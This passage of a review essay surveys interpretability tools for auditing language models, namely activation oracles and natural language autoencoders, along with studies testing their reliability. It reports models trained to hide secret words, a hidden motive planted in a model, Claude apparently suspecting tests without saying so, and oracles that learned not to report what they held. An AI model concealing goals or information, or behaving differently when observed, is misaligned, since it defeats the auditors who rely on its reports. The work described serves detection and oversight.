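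The team warned that the oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when it has little information. Simple prompting did well at detecting a model's factual errors without using any activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) later compared five ways to attach a confidence to the answers. Scoring each candidate answer directly worked best, but it requires an auditor to list the candidates in advance.

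### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by adding a second model. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens, and a reconstructor, which sees only z, produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training lowers the average of

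‖h − ĥ‖²

by rewarding the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Both start as copies of the target model.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each, and first trained both parts on these guesses. After this stage, the two parts explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and training on reconstruction raised this to 60 to 80 per cent.

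The descriptions led to at least one discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if it had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English and paired with replies left in the original language, and then found such data.

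Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether an AI agent could find a hidden motive that earlier researchers had planted in a model. Without access to the training data, agents given the descriptions succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, and agents without them in under 3 per cent. But the team read activations from the layer where earlier research had already located the motive, and at a later layer the descriptions did not name it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the planted documents, they did well with search alone and the descriptions added nothing.

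Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested but does not say so. The descriptions showed such signs in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26 per cent of problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent of ordinary use. Nobody can check these rates against Claude's actual beliefs. The researchers instead made the test prompts more realistic, which should reduce suspicion, and the rate fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations. They treat the figures as useful only for comparison.

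Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that training did not reduce this rate. For a text about Korean history, a description might name a source that the text never cites. Claims were more often right when they concerned broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred over neighbouring tokens. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for confirmation elsewhere. But it could measure these patterns only for claims about the input, because claims about the model's reasoning, which matter more to an auditor, cannot be checked against the text.

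### Tests of the new verbalisers

In July, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that oracles did worse when trained on the model they would audit. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy. The table gives the share of hidden words the oracles named exactly, for models trained only on the hiding game and willing to give hints.

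| Oracle trained on | Hidden word named (%) |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 |

A probe could still detect the hidden word inside the failing oracles, and undoing the oracle's training in a few middle layers made the word much more likely to appear in its answer. The oracle had the information and had learned not to report it, probably because a trace of the word was present throughout training but never helped to answer a question. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. The experiment covers one model and an artificial game, but an oracle's failure to report a secret is poor evidence that the model has none.

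Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check, since a good description should let the reconstructor rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this tests only whether the text identifies the activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared original descriptions with unrelated and slightly altered ones on one public model in October. The test fed the descriptions to the reconstructor and checked which produced a vector closer to the real activation. The original came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it came closer only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Only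 35 conversations supplied usable copies, so the margin of error includes 50 per cent.

On average, rewording a description without changing its meaning moved the rebuilt vector further from the original vector than making one claim false did. The reconstructor therefore responds mostly to how much of the wording changes. The study is a single-author draft and assumes that the original description is true, although such descriptions often contain errors. It also did not test a monitor that only reads the conversation, which might have solved every case.

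*How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a consistent result from an experiment on how training starts. Autoencoders that began from deliberately implausible guesses produced statements that were 99.3 per cent implausible, yet reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary ones. Like the random-network test, this experiment shows that an autoencoder can score well with bad explanations, so a rise in reconstruction accuracy is no reason to trust what the text claims.

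A smaller experiment suggests a partial fix. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about one model, describes a reward for naming only people, numbers and other details that appear in the input. The share of named details that proved correct rose from 0.12 to 0.42, and reconstruction barely changed. However, a verbaliser could also earn this reward by quoting more of the input, which would give an auditor no new information.

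### Lessons that carried over

The makers of the new verbalisers knew much of the earlier record. Subhash Kantamneni, whose earlier comparison had favoured logistic regression over dictionaries, helped to build both methods. Karvonen's team used strong baselines and adopted its critics' test within three months. Fraser-Taliente's team compared edits made through the descriptions with random edits. It also paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French to check for a private code between the two models, and these changes hardly affected reconstruction. The team's paper reports the false claims along with the successes, whereas outsiders had to discover that some saliency maps ignored the network.

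The team did not run the text-only baseline that Li and colleagues had used the previous year. It acknowledged that a language model given the whole input would probably score highly on all of its tests of what the descriptions recover. The evaluations in the main text also do not include a network with random weights. Because the verbaliser is a copy of the model it describes, its descriptions could also come from its own knowledge, as in the experiment with invented people. That may not matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a motive is anywhere in the model, but it weakens a claim about what the model was thinking at a particular word.

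Others have begun to fill such gaps. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a control that gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text. An oracle that only recovers the tokens would give the same answer each time. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtract the original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned copy. This removes much of what the two share, but they still recover the secret word for most of the models they tried.

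Researchers have adopted natural language autoencoders faster than they have run these checks. Anthropic used them in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before it published the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports that researchers also used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, and it introduces further tests of how much the descriptions help auditors.

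### Progress by Lakatos's standard

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists rarely abandon a central idea after one failed test. They protect it by changing the assumptions around it. He called a research programme progressive if those changes lead to predictions of new facts, some of which prove true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Newton's programme was progressive partly because Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. It is harder for a field to meet Lakatos's standard than to fit Kuhn's scheme of crisis and renewal.

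The central idea of interpretability is that people can find structure inside trained networks that explains their behaviour. If interpretability is a degenerating research programme in Lakatos's sense, each method's claim should shrink once somebody tests it, and the next method should bring new promises but no new discoveries. The last column of the table fits the prediction that claims shrink. Influence functions come closest to Lakatos's description, since researchers kept the formula and changed the question they used it to answer.

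A progressive programme should also turn up facts that nobody had looked for and that other methods confirm. The faulty translations in Claude's training data are an example, because the descriptions suggested where to look and the data could have been clean. But one success, chosen for publication by the method's developers, is weak evidence. The published cases do not include the number of other leads that failed, and in the exercise with the planted motive at least 85 per cent of the attempts failed. A record of every lead an audit follows, including the false ones, would test the two predictions far better than the dates in the table.
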